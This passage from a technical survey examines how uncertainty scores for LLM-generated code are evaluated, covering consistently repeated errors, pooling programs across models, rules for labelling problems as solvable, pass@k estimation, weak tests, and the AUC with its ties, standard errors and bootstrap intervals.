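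Some disagreement among incorrect programs can be expected, because correct programs all produce the same outputs while incorrect ones can produce many different outputs. *Code-MUE* relies on this idea and supports it with an experiment in which the program that agreed most with the others was often correct more than 80% of the time. But the experiment included only problems for which at least one of 100 programs was correct, so it provides no evidence about whether incorrect programs disagree on problems that a model never solves.

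### How often wrong programs agree

Valentin and colleagues ran DiffTrust on 16 models. On average, it found a disagreement on 69% of the MBPP problems where they observed an error, and on 66% of such problems in HumanEval. Where it found no disagreement, the mean error was 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% over all problems, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Agreement therefore indicates a lower error on average, but a substantial risk remains.

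The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Detection rate, MBPP | Detection rate, HumanEval | Mean error, HumanEval | Mean error with zero incoherence, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 92% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 65% | 75% | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% | 6.1% | 5.3% |

For Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, learning that the programs agreed lowered the expected error only from 6.3% to 6.0%, so agreement was very weak evidence of correctness. The two Claude models gave less varied programs at the temperature used, 0.6, which probably explains this better than accuracy alone does. DeepSeek-Coder R1 was almost as accurate as Claude 4 Opus, but its programs varied more (mean incoherence on HumanEval was 0.036, compared with 0.007) and its errors were much easier to detect.

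If a batch contains both correct and wrong programs, some input must separate them. So DiffTrust misses an error either because all ten programs make the same mistake or because they differ only on inputs that it rarely tries. Some of the apparent shared mistakes on MBPP may come from flaws in the benchmark. Even the most accurate model had a mean error of 22.9% there, and Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that task descriptions can be ambiguous and reference solutions wrong. If every program follows one sensible reading of a vague task and the reference solution follows another, the programs will agree and all be marked wrong.

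In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured consistent errors more directly. They drew six programs for each easy LiveCodeBench problem and looked at the problems where at least three were wrong. At least five of the six programs behaved identically on 31% of these problems for GLM4-9B and on 49% for Qwen3-8B. These matching programs must be wrong, since at most three of the six can be correct. Consistent errors can therefore be common, though the percentages may not carry over to harder problems or to models stronger than these two small ones.

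In one of their examples, a program must find how many elements to remove from the end of a list to collect all the numbers from 1 to k. Three programs from Qwen3-8B counted only the removed numbers between 1 and k. For the list [1, 7, 2] and k = 2, the right answer is 3, but a program with this mistake returns 2. The three programs were written differently but behaved identically, so their semantic entropy was zero.

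*Code-MUE* describes a similar case from HumanEval, where the task is to return the even digits between two integers. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B kept writing programs that returned even integers such as 10 and 12, although the only even digits are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. None of its programs passed, yet its uncertainty score was 0.0485 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt's example, whose answer runs from 2 to 8, fits both readings. The paper suggests that the model had seen many more programs for finding even integers than for finding even digits.

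Consistent errors may become a larger share of all errors as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied this in question answering, using Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. It calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as that answer. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more so.

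Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low AUC for self-consistent errors follows almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero when all the samples mean the same thing. The trend with model size is more informative because, if it also holds for code, a disagreement score could become worse at separating a model's successes from its failures even as the model makes fewer mistakes.

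### Pooling programs from several models

One response is to compare programs from different models, which may make different mistakes. When Wei and colleagues took three programs from GLM4-9B and three from Qwen3-8B, the share of problems with a wrong cluster of at least five programs fell to 6%. A cluster that large must include programs from both models, so both must have made the same mistake.

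Their ensemble semantic entropy averages the models' cluster shares and computes the entropy of the result. It splits into two parts:

Ensemble entropy = average entropy of the individual models + Jensen–Shannon divergence between them

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the models' distributions over clusters differ. Suppose all of one model's programs make the same mistake and all of the other's make a different one. Each model's entropy is zero, but the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, so the pooled score is high. If both models make the same mistake, the entropy and the divergence are both zero, and the score does not reveal the error.

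Wei and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench with 12 programs per problem, drawing six from each model when they pooled two. They report the Pearson correlation between the uncertainty score and the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed. This correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and a more negative value is better here. Adding GLM4-9B to Qwen3-8B improved the correlation from −0.674 to −0.740, and adding Qwen3-Coder-30B to gpt-oss-20B improved it from −0.596 to −0.712.

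These gains look smaller once we also compare the pool with the second model on its own:

| First model | Second model | First alone | Second alone | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GLM4-9B | −0.674 | −0.737 | −0.740 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | −0.596 | −0.668 | −0.712 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | −0.686 | −0.674 | −0.704 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3-8B | −0.668 | −0.674 | −0.699 |
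| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | −0.669 | −0.596 | −0.675 |
| Qwen3-Coder-485B | gpt-oss-120B | −0.630 | −0.669 | −0.664 |

GLM4-9B alone did almost as well as the pool that contained it. The pool of gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Coder-30B beat its better member by 0.044, the largest such gain in the table. The pool of the two strongest models did slightly worse than gpt-oss-120B alone. These comparisons aren't exact, because a pool's correctness is measured over both models' programs, so the quantity being predicted changes along with the score.

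Pooling two models' programs also makes the score less suitable for deciding whether one particular model can solve a problem. If one model always solves it and the other always makes the same mistake, the pooled entropy is 0.69, the same as if each model always made a different mistake. The pooled score is reasonable for a user who might receive either model's program.

### When different models share mistakes

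Software engineers have met this difficulty in N-version programming, where several teams independently write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the output. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers implement one specification and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using 48 programs from five agent systems and a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even when the programs came from different agent systems, 87 of the 158 pairs in which both had failures failed on exactly the same inputs.

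The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to use the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through all three can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. The affected conditions have yes-or-no answers, so programs that get the same condition wrong on the same input give the same answer.

Majority voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 over all possible groups of three. But the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419, which suggests that voting removed isolated mistakes but not the shared one.

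The same experiment shows how easily random inputs can miss a difference. Within each programming language, two or more programs failed together on 419 of the million inputs. A test with 1,000 random inputs would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any of them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with 12 models, 224 contest problems and five programming languages. They first discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. If two of the remaining programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, and their failures are independent, both would fail the same test in FᵢFⱼ/T cases on average. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than that, and 72% did on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size. Some of the overlap may arise because some tests are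 harder than others, which the formula doesn't account for.

Majority votes among three programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement in reliability that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for three programs from one model. Still, no combination was more reliable than the best single model.

These results probably overstate the problem for disagreement scores, because two programs can fail the same test with different wrong outputs, which a score would detect. Nogueira and colleagues also found that one underlying mistake can show up in many ways. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, although most of them shared a root cause. This variety is a problem for voting, but it helps a score that only needs the programs to behave differently.

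*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better measure for this purpose. Among pairs of answers from two models where at least one answer is wrong, it measures how often both are wrong in the same way. The paper applies this measure to GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Applying it to program outputs would show how many errors a pooled score must miss.

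Outside programming, studies differ widely on how often models make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Their questions were open-ended, which allows more kinds of wrong answers. Most programming tasks do too, but those with yes-or-no outputs are closer to multiple choice.

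It is also unclear whether pooling will work better or worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to share errors, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger code models had more distinctive failures. The code results are more relevant here, but they don't include the largest frontier models.

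## What counts as a problem the model can solve?

To test an uncertainty score, researchers first have to sort problems into those the model can solve and those it can't. The model solves many problems on some attempts but not others, so the groups depend heavily on where researchers put these problems.

Rathnasuriya and Yang graded four open code models on the 378 tasks of MBPP+, first using one program per task and later using up to 50 programs sampled per task at a temperature of 0.8.

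| Model | Failed with one program | Unsolved after 50 programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 204 (54%) | about 90 (24%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 128 (34%) | about 57 (15%) |
| OpenCoder | 109 (29%) | 45–50 (12–13%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 129 (34%) | 45–50 (12–13%) |

For every model, more than half of the tasks that it failed with one program were tasks that it could solve in 50 attempts.

### The rules in use

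Under the simplest rule, a problem counts as solvable if a single program passes every test. He and colleagues apply this rule to the first of their ten samples. It suits a user who will receive one program and wants to know whether it is right. It also suits DSDE, which measures disagreement with that same program. But the label depends partly on luck, since a second run could give the opposite result. Grading the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely token removes most of the luck, but that program can fail even if most of the random samples pass.

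*Code-MUE* counts a problem as solvable if the model produces at least one passing program in 100 samples. Chen and colleagues point out that this is like letting someone who already knows the tests pick the best program. The label is therefore most useful for a system that will check its programs later and only has to decide whether more sampling is worthwhile. For its rank correlations, *Code-MUE* instead uses whether the returned program passes, so its AUCs and correlations measure different things.

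A threshold on the pass rate, such as "at least half of the samples pass", measures whether the model solves a problem reliably. If more than half pass, the correct programs outnumber the wrong ones, and a majority vote will return a correct program. A vote can also succeed below that threshold. On problem D in the eight-problem example, only four of ten programs are correct, but they form the largest cluster.

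He and colleagues also use a graded measure, the share of tests that the first program passes. Unlike a strict pass or fail, it separates near misses from hopeless attempts. However, a program that passes 90% of the tests is still wrong, and the 90% depends on how many easy cases the test writer included. Chen and colleagues avoided this measure on APPS, an older collection of contest problems. The creators of APPS had reported it only because so few programs passed every test that the strict results were noisy. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against the related mistake of treating the tests within one submission as independent attempts at the problem.

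A graded measure also needs a cut-off if it is used for an AUC, because an AUC compares two groups. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of the cut-off in question answering, where researchers often score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer. For two common similarity measures, agreement with human graders depended strongly on the cut-off, and the best cut-off varied between tasks.

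Whether a program passes every test depends partly on the time limit the evaluator sets. Chen and colleagues gave Codex 1,000 attempts at each APPS problem, with a three-second limit. It solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems, or 7.9% when they also counted programs that timed out on some tests but gave no wrong output.

Here is how the eight problems come out under three of these rules:

| Problem | Programs that pass | Any of ten passes | At least half pass | Chance that the first program passes |
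|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | solvable | solvable | 100% |
| B | 9 | solvable | solvable | 90% |
| C | 7 | solvable | solvable | 70% |
| D | 4 | solvable | not solvable | 40% |
| E | 1 | solvable | not solvable | 10% |
| F, G, H | 0 | not solvable | not solvable | 0% |

Only D and E change groups, but they have the highest disagreement rates after H. Moving them to the unsolved group raises the AUC of the disagreement rate from 0.50 to 0.77, even though the programs and their scores stay the same. If we grade only the first program, the labels for B to E vary from run to run. We would get the same labels as under "at least half pass" only 34% of the time.

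### Estimating pass@k

To estimate the chance that at least one of k programs passes, Chen and colleagues draw n programs, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. If we pick k of the n at random, the chance that all of them fail is the number of ways to choose k failing programs divided by the number of ways to choose any k. The estimate for one problem is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

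where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If fewer than k programs fail, every choice includes a passing one and the estimate is 1. For problem E, with n = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, it is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5. That makes sense, because a random half of the programs includes the one that passes half of the time.

Putting the observed pass rate p into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives an estimate of pass@k that is too low on average. For problem E the formula gives 0.41, which would be correct if the model's true pass rate were 0.1. But ten samples give only a rough estimate of that rate, and the errors don't cancel out when 1 − p is raised to the fifth power. If the true pass rate is 0.1, pass@5 is 0.41, but the formula gives an average of 0.35 over many sets of ten samples. The estimator of Chen and colleagues gives an average of 0.41.

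With k = 1, the estimator is the pass rate, c/n. With k = n, it is 1 if any program passes and 0 otherwise, so *Code-MUE*'s label is a pass@100 estimate from exactly 100 samples. That estimate is unbiased but very noisy, because it can only be 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues drew 200 programs per problem for k up to 100, and *Beyond Pass@k* recommends that n be reasonably large compared with k.

The choice of k changes the results a great deal. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval at k = 1, 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100.

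### How the number of samples changes the labels

If each program a model writes for a problem passes with probability p, at least one of N programs passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The table applies this to the three Codex problems with pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and to a problem that a model solves once in 100 tries.

| True pass rate | Solvable with 1 program | Solvable with 10 programs | Solvable with 100 programs |
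|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

A problem that the model solves in 1% of samples on average counts as solvable 63% of the time with 100 samples, but only 10% of the time with ten. Two teams that each drew 100 samples would disagree about it 46% of the time. With enough samples, any problem with a pass rate above zero will count as solvable, so calling a problem "unsolvable" means little without stating the number of samples.

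Experiments that vary the number of samples, N, are harder to interpret when the labels may also depend on N. *Code-MUE* reports that its AUC rises as N goes from 5 to 100, but doesn't specify whether the labels always came from all 100 programs. If they came from the same N programs as the score, some problems moved from the unsolved group to the solved group as N increased, so the AUCs were calculated on different groups.

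A pass rate estimated from sampled programs has sampling error, so a problem can fall on the wrong side of a threshold by chance. The standard error for n programs is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true pass rate. For ten programs and a true rate of 0.5, this is 0.16, so observed rates of 0.3 or 0.7 would be unsurprising. Suppose a problem counts as solvable when at least half of the sampled programs pass, and the model's true pass rate on problem D is 0.4. D would count as solvable in 37% of samples of ten programs, but in only about 3% of samples of 100.

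Zero passes out of ten also doesn't show that the model can't solve a problem. If the true pass rate were 0.26, all ten programs would still fail about 5% of the time, so we can't rule out that the model solves F, G or H one time in five. After 100 failures with no passes, we could rule out a pass rate above about 3% with the same confidence.

Sampling error matters less if the model solves most problems either almost always or almost never. Rathnasuriya and Yang found roughly this pattern when they sampled 50 programs per task, with most tasks either reliably solved or persistently unsolved.

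### Weak tests

More samples don't help if the tests accept wrong programs. EvalPlus showed in 2023 that the original HumanEval tests often did so, and later work has found the same problem in harder benchmarks. In *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests increased, even for strong reasoning models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measured the remaining errors in LiveCodeBench more directly. It resubmitted 216 repaired programs that had passed the LiveCodeBench tests but differed from the reference repair to LeetCode's official judge, which runs a fuller set of tests. Four programs (1.85%) failed. The paper also cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 programs written from scratch, which are closer to the programs that uncertainty studies grade. Both samples are small, but they suggest that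 a few percent of the programs that pass a well-tested benchmark are wrong.

The any-of-N rule is especially vulnerable to weak tests, because every extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass. Suppose the model can't solve a problem, but 2% of its wrong programs happen to pass the tests. With ten samples, the problem counts as solved 18% of the time. With 100 samples, this rises to 87%. If half the samples had to pass, the problem would almost never count as solved. But no rule helps if all the programs make the same mistake and the tests miss it, because every program then passes.

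### Faulty problems

The opposite error occurs when the benchmark rejects sensible programs from the model because the problem statement is ambiguous or the expected outputs are wrong.

In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a training set of contest problems written by language models. They took the expected outputs from a majority vote among several models' solutions. They discarded about 36.9% of the problems because GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, had a pass rate of zero on the resulting tests. They thought a task that such a capable model fails completely is probably ambiguous or incomplete.

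Their audit of 150 randomly chosen training tasks gives some reason to suspect the data. They judged 90.0% of the tasks well defined, and only 87.3% had correct expected outputs. Nearly all the wrong outputs were empty because the tasks asked for a function without specifying an input and output format. These rates should not carry over to LiveCodeBench, whose problems come from real contests and have had far more human checking.

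How strongly failure suggests that a problem is faulty also depends on the model. In 2021, Chen and colleagues used a similar filter, dropping training tasks that Codex failed 100 times out of 100, but they described those tasks as "either ambiguous or too difficult". For Codex, difficulty was often the more likely explanation. Some of the problems that Wu and colleagues discarded may also have been too hard for GPT-5 rather than faulty.

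Faulty problems make up a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. If 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 problems are faulty, a model that solves half of the sound problems fails 510, including the 20 faulty ones, so faults account for about 4% of its failures. A model that solves 95% of the sound problems fails only 69, and faults account for 29% of them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, was 97%. At that score, 15 faulty tasks would explain all the remaining failures.

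### What wrong labels do to the AUC

Let α be the share of the "solved" group that the model did not really solve, and β the share of the "unsolved" group that it did. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the uncertainty score, then

Observed AUC = 0.5 + (AUC − 0.5)(1 − α − β)

To see why, we can pick one problem at random from each group. Both labels are right with probability (1 − α)(1 − β), and the score's ranking then agrees with the labels with probability equal to the true AUC. Both labels are wrong with probability αβ, and the probability of agreement is then 1 − AUC. Otherwise, exactly one label is wrong, so the two problems are really of the same kind and the ranking agrees with the labels half the time. Weighting each case by its probability and adding them up gives the formula.

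Santilli and colleagues derive the sum of these cases in their appendix. The same linear relationship appears in earlier work on training classifiers with unreliable labels, such as *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019).

With a true AUC of 0.80, α = 0.1 and β = 0, the observed AUC is 0.77. If 6.5% of the "solved" group is wrong, the observed AUC is 0.78, so random errors at the rates found in LiveCodeBench would lower it only slightly. Faulty problems could lower it more. If the programs for the 20 faulty problems above were all really correct, a true AUC of 0.80 for both models would be observed as 0.79 for the weaker model and 0.71 for the stronger one. The score would then seem to work less well on the stronger model.

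Random errors also shrink the gap between two scores, but on average they preserve the order if α + β is less than 1. Comparing several scores on the same labels is therefore safer than comparing AUCs from different benchmarks.

### When the mislabelled programs agree

The formula fails when labelling errors are related to the score, and there is good reason to expect this with programs. A mistake that shows only on a rare input can go undetected by both the hidden tests and the probe inputs. If all the samples share that mistake, they will agree on the probe inputs and pass the hidden tests.

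For example, take 100 solved and 100 unsolved problems. On 80 of the unsolved ones the wrong programs scatter, and these problems all get higher uncertainty scores than any solved problem. On the other 20 the model makes consistent errors, and these all get lower scores than any solved problem. The true AUC is 0.80. Now suppose weak tests move ten of the unsolved problems into the solved group:

| Problems that the tests wrongly accept | Observed AUC |
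|---|---|
| Ten chosen at random from the unsolved problems | 0.77 |
| Ten with consistent errors | 0.89 |
| All 20 with consistent errors | 1.00 |

When the tests accept the consistent errors, they count failures that the score cannot detect as successes, which raises the observed AUC. If the tests miss all 20 errors, the score looks perfect. Santilli and colleagues prove more generally that the observed AUC is too high if a wrong answer is more likely to be marked correct when the model is confident.

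Wrong expected outputs can lower the AUC. If they move ten randomly chosen problems from the solved group to the unsolved group, the AUC falls to 0.77. If they move the ten on which the model's correct programs agree most, it falls to 0.73. An ambiguous problem statement can lower or raise the AUC. It lowers the AUC if all the programs follow a reading that the tests reject. If the programs split between the readings, the problem gets a high uncertainty score, which raises the AUC if the problem counts as unsolved.

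*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) finds that the size of such a distortion depends on the share of affected examples and on how differently the score ranks them. The distortion can therefore differ between scores and change which one looks best. Santilli and colleagues saw this in question answering. Using answer length as the uncertainty score did about as well as serious methods under some automatic grading schemes, but it came last when a language model graded the answers. The language model's grades agreed better with those of human graders.

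For code, weak tests would understate the accuracy of any method that catches errors a model makes consistently, such as pooling programs from two models. When the method correctly warns of a mistake that the tests miss, the warning counts as a false alarm.

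## How is the AUC computed, and how far can it be trusted?

Once every problem has a label and an uncertainty score, we can compute the AUC by counting. Estimating how much the AUC would change with a different set of problems takes more work.

### From a threshold to an area

Suppose we flag every problem whose uncertainty score is at or above some threshold. Unsolved problems are the positive class, the ones we want to detect. The true-positive rate is the share of unsolved problems that we flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of solved problems that we flag. If we lower the threshold and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, we get the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve.

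These are the steps for the eight-problem example, using the disagreement rate as the score. A problem counts as solved if any of its ten programs passes, so F, G and H are unsolved.

| Problems flagged | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 1/3 |
| H, D | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| H, D, E | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| H, D, E, C | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| H, D, E, C, G | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| H, D, E, C, G, B | 4/5 | 2/3 |
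| All eight | 1 | 1 |

Each solved problem that we flag moves the curve one fifth to the right. The height at that point is the share of unsolved problems with higher scores than that solved problem. The area under the curve is therefore the share of unsolved–solved pairs in which the unsolved problem has the higher score, with ties counting half. A and F both score 0, so they enter together in the last step, where the curve rises diagonally. The area is 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 5/6 = 0.50.

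Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this to radiologists using pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. They also pointed out that the share of correctly ordered pairs is the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic, an established measure of whether one group tends to have higher values than another. So we can compute the AUC without drawing the curve. We score each pair 1 if the unsolved problem has the higher uncertainty, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise, then average the scores.

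| Unsolved problem | Points under "any of ten passes" | Points under "at least half pass" |
|---|---|---|
| D | (solved) | 3 |
| E | (solved) | 3 |
| F | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | 2 | 2 |
| H | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 7.5 of 15 | 11.5 of 15 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| AUC without problem F | 7 of 10 = 0.70 | 11 of 12 = 0.92 |

Problem F, on which all ten programs make the same mistake, lowers the AUC by 0.20 under one rule and 0.15 under the other.

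Semantic entropy gives the same AUCs as the disagreement rate. It reverses the order of D and E, but those two are always in the same group, so they never form a pair that counts toward the AUC. The number of clusters does slightly worse, at 0.47 and 0.73, because it doesn't separate B from G.

### Ties

Ties are rare for scores with many decimal places, but they are common for disagreement scores. Ten programs can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, so a benchmark of several hundred problems must contain many repeats. The largest group of ties is usually at zero, where all the programs behave alike. Scores that weight clusters by distance break some of the other ties, but not the ties at zero.

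The results from Valentin and colleagues show how much the treatment of ties can affect the AUC. DiffTrust found some disagreement on 69% of the MBPP problems with an observed error. If problems without errors never show any disagreement, as their inequality implies, then the AUC with ties counted as half is 0.69 + 0.31/2 ≈ 0.84. Counting ties as correct would give 1.00, and counting them as wrong would give 0.69.

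Some code unintentionally breaks ties by sorting the problems by score and processing them one at a time, which leaves tied problems in their original file order. If the file lists the unsolved problems first, the AUC will be too high. *ppAURORA* (2021) presents a method for computing the AUC on private data. One version of the method needs less computation but assumes there are no ties, and the paper warns that when there are ties, the result depends on the order of the samples.

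Counting ties as full wins can make a worthless score look useful. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on predicting loan defaults, shows that a score with no predictive power then gets an AUC of ½ + P(tie)/2, where P(tie) is the chance that two random cases have the same score. If 60% of problems score zero and the rest all have different scores, P(tie) is 0.36 and the AUC is 0.68 rather than 0.5.

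Even with correct counting, ties limit the AUC. If a share z of each group scores zero, the highest possible AUC is (1 − z) + z²/2. The sentence classifier that Bouchard and colleagues tried put all the programs in one cluster for more than 80% of problems. With z = 0.8 in both groups, the limit is 0.52, which is close to what they measured.

### The standard error

An AUC from a few hundred problems is an estimate, and another few hundred would give a different one. Hanley and McNeil give a formula for its standard error. Let θ be the AUC, u the number of unsolved problems and s the number of solved ones. Then

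SE = √{[θ(1 − θ) + (u − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (us)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random unsolved problems both outrank one random solved problem, and Q₂ is the probability that one random unsolved problem outranks two random solved ones. The formula includes both terms because pairs that share a problem are not independent. Hanley and McNeil found that both probabilities depend mostly on θ, and suggested the approximations Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ).

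In Rathnasuriya and Yang's experiments, DeepSeek-Coder passed 250 MBPP+ tasks and failed 128, and two of their uncertainty scores had an AUC of 0.60. With θ = 0.60, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.45. The numerator is 0.24 + 8.71 + 22.41 = 31.36 and the denominator is 128 × 250 = 32,000. The standard error is the square root of their ratio, 0.031, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.54 to 0.66. Treating the 32,000 pairs as independent would have given a standard error of 0.003, which is far too small.

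*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the approximation on 40 data sets with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores instead of the AUC alone. The two agreed closely, and the largest gaps were on the data sets with only 8 and 16 positives. But the formula assumes a continuous score, so it is less trustworthy when a large share of problems tie at zero.

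The standard error grows quickly when one of the groups becomes small, as the unsolved group does when a strong model solves nearly all the problems in a benchmark. The table assumes an AUC of 0.80.

| Share of problems solved | Failures out of 1,000 | Standard error | Failures out of 164 (HumanEval) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 0.014 | 82 | 0.035 |
| 83% | 170 | 0.021 | 28 | 0.052 |
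| 95% | 50 | 0.038 | 8 | 0.095 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.085 | 2 | 0.19 |

When failures are scarce, the standard error at this AUC is roughly 0.27 divided by the square root of the number of failures, so adding more problems that the model solves barely reduces it. Hanley and McNeil note that estimates near 1 skew towards 0.5, so a symmetric interval around such an estimate is misleading.

He and colleagues tested models that solved between 31% and 83% of LiveCodeBench with one sample, so even the strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, failed a fair number of problems. But they varied the number of programs and inputs on a set of 50 tasks, of which Opus 4.5 would fail only about nine, so the standard error of its AUC on that set is about 0.09. Changing the number of programs moved the AUC by at most 0.024.

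They also report an AUC of 0.8413 ± 0.0005 for DSDE with GPT-4o-mini. The ± covers only variation from the fuzzer's random seed, since they kept the problems and programs fixed. For 1,000 problems, half of them solved, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.0125, 25 times the reported ±0.0005.

### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty without a formula. From a benchmark of N problems, we draw N at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and compute the AUC of the draw. We repeat this a couple of thousand times and take the middle 95% of the AUCs as an interval. The interval can be lopsided, and it accounts for ties. A draw may contain only solved or only unsolved problems, which leaves no pairs to compare. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) discards such draws, which would make up about 2% of all draws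 for the eight-problem example under "any of ten passes".

Each draw must take whole problems, with all their programs. Some studies grade every sampled program, so ten programs for each of 100 problems give 1,000 graded cases. But programs for the same problem tend to pass or fail together, and they share one disagreement score. If they always passed or failed together, the 1,000 cases would hold no more information than 100, and a standard error that treated them as independent would be too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, cites an underestimate by a factor of more than three for repeated samples from real evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for this dependence.

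In the eight-problem example, treating the 80 programs as separate cases gives 49 failures, 31 passes and an AUC of 0.69. The formula then gives a standard error of 0.06, which makes the experiment look moderately informative. With the eight problems as the cases, the standard error is about 0.2, so the example can only illustrate the arithmetic.

Variants of one coding task are also related cases, so a bootstrap should keep them together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrased questions. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) used many reworded or garbled versions of coding task descriptions, and found that uncertainty early in the model's output predicted failure with an AUC of only about 0.55 to 0.60.

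### Comparing two scores

Researchers usually want to know whether one score is better than another. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a study needs 176 positives and 176 negatives for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUCs of 0.825 and 0.90. He et al. found AUCs of 0.826 for SDE and 0.844 for DSDE with GPT-4o-mini. By the same method, detecting a gap that small would take about 3,200 solved and 3,200 unsolved problems for each score.

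Those numbers assume that each score gets its own set of problems. When both scores use the same problems, as SDE and DSDE did, much of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two AUC estimates, then

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

If two AUCs each have a standard error of 0.03, their difference has a standard error of 0.042 when the correlation r between them is zero and 0.019 when r is 0.8. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) provides a table for finding r. It is now easier to use the bootstrap, computing both AUCs on every draw and measuring the spread of their difference. Checking whether the two AUCs' separate confidence intervals overlap is a poor test because it ignores the correlation.

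A paired comparison requires testing both methods on the same cases. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates a model's uncertainty from its outputs alone, leaves two baselines out of its significance tests because they were tested on a smaller set of examples.

Pairing helps less when the two AUCs are computed from different labels. Rathnasuriya and Yang compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using a bootstrap paired by task. For DeepSeek-Coder, tuning raised the AUC of average token confidence by 0.126, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 0.209. For OpenCoder, it changed the AUC by −0.014, with an interval from −0.091 to 0.065, so the direction of the effect is unclear. These intervals are about as wide as we would expect without pairing, probably because the base and tuned models fail different tasks. Their AUCs then have less sampling error in common, so less of it cancels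 in the difference.

When many scores are tried, the best one's lead is partly due to chance. Rathnasuriya and Yang tried 17 scores that use generated programs. If all 17 were worthless and independent, the best would still reach an AUC of about 0.56 on DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP+ results. Many of the scores are closely related, so the actual effect of chance is smaller. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* does not correct for its many comparisons and therefore calls its intervals exploratory.

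### What the AUC leaves out

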